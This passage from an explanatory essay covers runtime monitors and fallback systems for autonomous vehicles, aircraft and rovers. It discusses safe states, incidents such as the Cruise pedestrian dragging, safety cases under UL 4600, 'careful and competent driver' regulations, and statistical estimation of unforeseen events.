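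The guarantee doesn't cover a hazard that the monitor can't sense or a limit that nobody wrote down. It may also fail if the monitor and the complex controller share a fault. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main concern about shared faults in nuclear plants is a software fault repeated in every identical copy, and that engineers usually respond by building the copies differently.

Several machines together are harder to protect than one. Two drones might each swerve to avoid a third and hit each other, even though each drone's monitor made a reasonable choice. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex for groups, but notes that engineers then have to reason about interactions as well as individual decisions. A monitor can also keep a machine safe from moment to moment while its mission fails. A delivery vehicle might take so many detours to avoid collisions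 that it lacks the charge to finish its route. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes checking each high-level command for the risk of mission failure as well as for safety.

Auto GCAS is a monitor of this kind and has saved lives. Garmin's Autoland, certified in 2020, is a more elaborate backup for small aircraft. It chooses an airport, announces its plans by radio and lands without a pilot's help. In December 2025 it landed a King Air in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure, its first complete use in a real emergency.

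Experience on the road is harder to judge. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mobileye was using RSS in its test fleet of automated cars, but gave no crash results. In Tempe, a monitor that braked for any object in the car's path, whatever its class, might have prevented the crash. But to be usable, it would also have needed to avoid braking for steam and plastic bags.

### Safe states

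A backup works best if it can bring the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without harm after something goes wrong. Some machines have one within easy reach:

| Machine | Response to an unforeseen situation | How long that is likely to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rover on the ground | Stop and wait for instructions | Days or longer |
| Car on a quiet street | Stop at the side of the road | Until help arrives |
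| Car on a motorway | Reach the hard shoulder or an exit, or stop in the lane if neither is possible | Perhaps only seconds in the lane |
| Aircraft in flight | Keep flying and find somewhere to land | Until the fuel runs out, if the aircraft still flies normally |

For a rover, the single rule "stop and ask" covers many situations nobody foresaw. Stopping isn't always enough, since even a parked rover needs power, and the solar-powered Opportunity stopped communicating during a dust storm in 2018. But a gap in the specification usually causes only a delay. Having a safe state also reduces how much engineers have to test, so they could put the Onboard Planner into use without testing every possible schedule.

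A car can stop within seconds, but the place where it stops may be dangerous. On a motorway bend where drivers can see only 90 m ahead, a surprised driver travelling at 30 m/s needs 109 m to stop and will hit a stationary car. The designers therefore have to specify how the car finds a safe place to stop, and that part of the specification can also have gaps.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, which its designers had intended as the safe response. It dragged her about 6 m, so staying where it was would have been safer.

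An aircraft in flight cannot make itself safe by stopping. Its backup system has to keep it under control, avoid other traffic and bad weather, and land it, so the backup needs many of the abilities of the system it replaces. Auto GCAS can be much simpler because it flies for only a few seconds before returning control to the pilot, who will probably wake up if they have passed out.

The expected harm from a gap in a specification depends on how often the machine meets a situation the specification doesn't cover, how often its fallback fails there, and how much harm each failure causes. Suppose an aircraft meets such a situation once in 1,000 hours, and regulators allow one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a common target in aviation. The fallback can then fail at most once in a million attempts. If a rover has the same gap, its fallback can fail to get it to the next waypoint far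 more often, provided that the rover can still stop.

### Safety cases

Since designers can't list every situation, regulators need another way to decide whether a system is safe enough. One is a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, sets out what such an argument for an autonomous product should cover. It includes long lists of hazards to consider but doesn't set a pass mark for driving. It also calls for measurements after release that can show whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

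*The missing link* (2021) illustrates this reasoning with part of a safety case for a car that interrupts its braking because its perception system misses the vehicle ahead. Physical analysis and simulation showed that at least 14 misses were needed for a dangerous interruption, so the safety case puts the probability of a crash from fewer misses at about zero. Some sequences of 14 or more misses would also be harmless, because the car's tracking software fills in short gaps, but the safety case conservatively counts them all as crashes.

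An outsider can check each step of such an argument, including whether the simulation used realistic braking and whether the list of hazards left one out. But the company usually writes the case for its own product and has an interest in a favourable conclusion. Topcu and colleagues recommend stating explicitly what an assurance argument does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in its assumptions. Even then, somebody has to judge whether the argument is convincing. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one.

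### The careful and competent driver

Recent laws compare self-driving vehicles with good human drivers. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The United Nations has adopted a similar standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that a January 2026 draft required automated driving systems to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Governments adopted the rules on 24 June in two votes, because two groups of countries belong to different agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries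 in the first group will accept each other's vehicle approvals without further checks. The second group, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement. UN officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

Manufacturers will need a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, and continuous monitoring of their vehicles on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and road tests among the required evidence. According to a GlobalAutoRegs report of a UN meeting in March, the draft relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

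These standards replace a list of situations with a judgement about what a good driver would do, so a court or regulator can apply them to a situation that nobody foresaw. They help engineers less, because software can't check whether it is being "careful" the way it can check a distance of 79 m. Engineers still have to turn the standards into rules, examples or rewards, each of which has its own difficulties.

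The comparison is also ambiguous, because it could apply to a fleet's average record or to each decision. Suppose a fleet causes half as many deaths per mile as careful human drivers, but one of its cars hits a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have seen. The fleet meets the standard on average, but that car's decision does not. A regulator who looks only at the average may leave an easily corrected fault in place, while one who punishes every such mistake may block a fleet that would save lives overall.

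### Evidence that would settle the matter

A low crash rate would be good evidence that a system is safe, but it wouldn't show that the limited specification was the reason. The complex controller might be driving well, or remote staff might be helping with difficult situations. To find out whether it was the specification, researchers would also need a log of every time the monitor took over, every time a measured value broke an assumption, and every serious event that the monitor missed.

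They could then sort the crashes and near misses by cause. In some, the software will have failed to follow its specification, which better engineering can fix. In others, an assumption will have been false, for example because the car ahead braked harder than B. The events that no rule covered matter most for this dispute. If a limited specification is enough, these events should be rare, and the fallback should usually prevent harm when they happen.

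The log could also help to estimate how much remains undiscovered. A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, uses the kinds of event that have appeared only once. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events.

Suppose a fleet records 1,000 takeovers of 60 different kinds, and 20 of those kinds have occurred only once. About 2% of future takeovers should then be of a kind nobody has seen. If the fleet has a takeover every 1,000 miles and drives 50 million miles a year, that would mean about 1,000 unfamiliar events in the first year, though the rate should fall as the fleet gains experience. The estimate excludes events that the monitor doesn't detect, doesn't measure how dangerous the unfamiliar events will be, and no longer applies if the fleet moves to a city with different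 roads or weather.

Independent testers could look for the missing cases by designing hazards within the stated ODD, keeping them secret from the manufacturer, and recording whether the monitor and fallback prevented harm. Secrecy matters because developers can tune a system to pass known scenarios without making it better at similar ones, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn. Testers should also include cases in which stopping is the wrong response, like the one in San Francisco. A high success rate on hazards that the designers had not considered would be strong evidence that their limited specification is enough, at least within that ODD.
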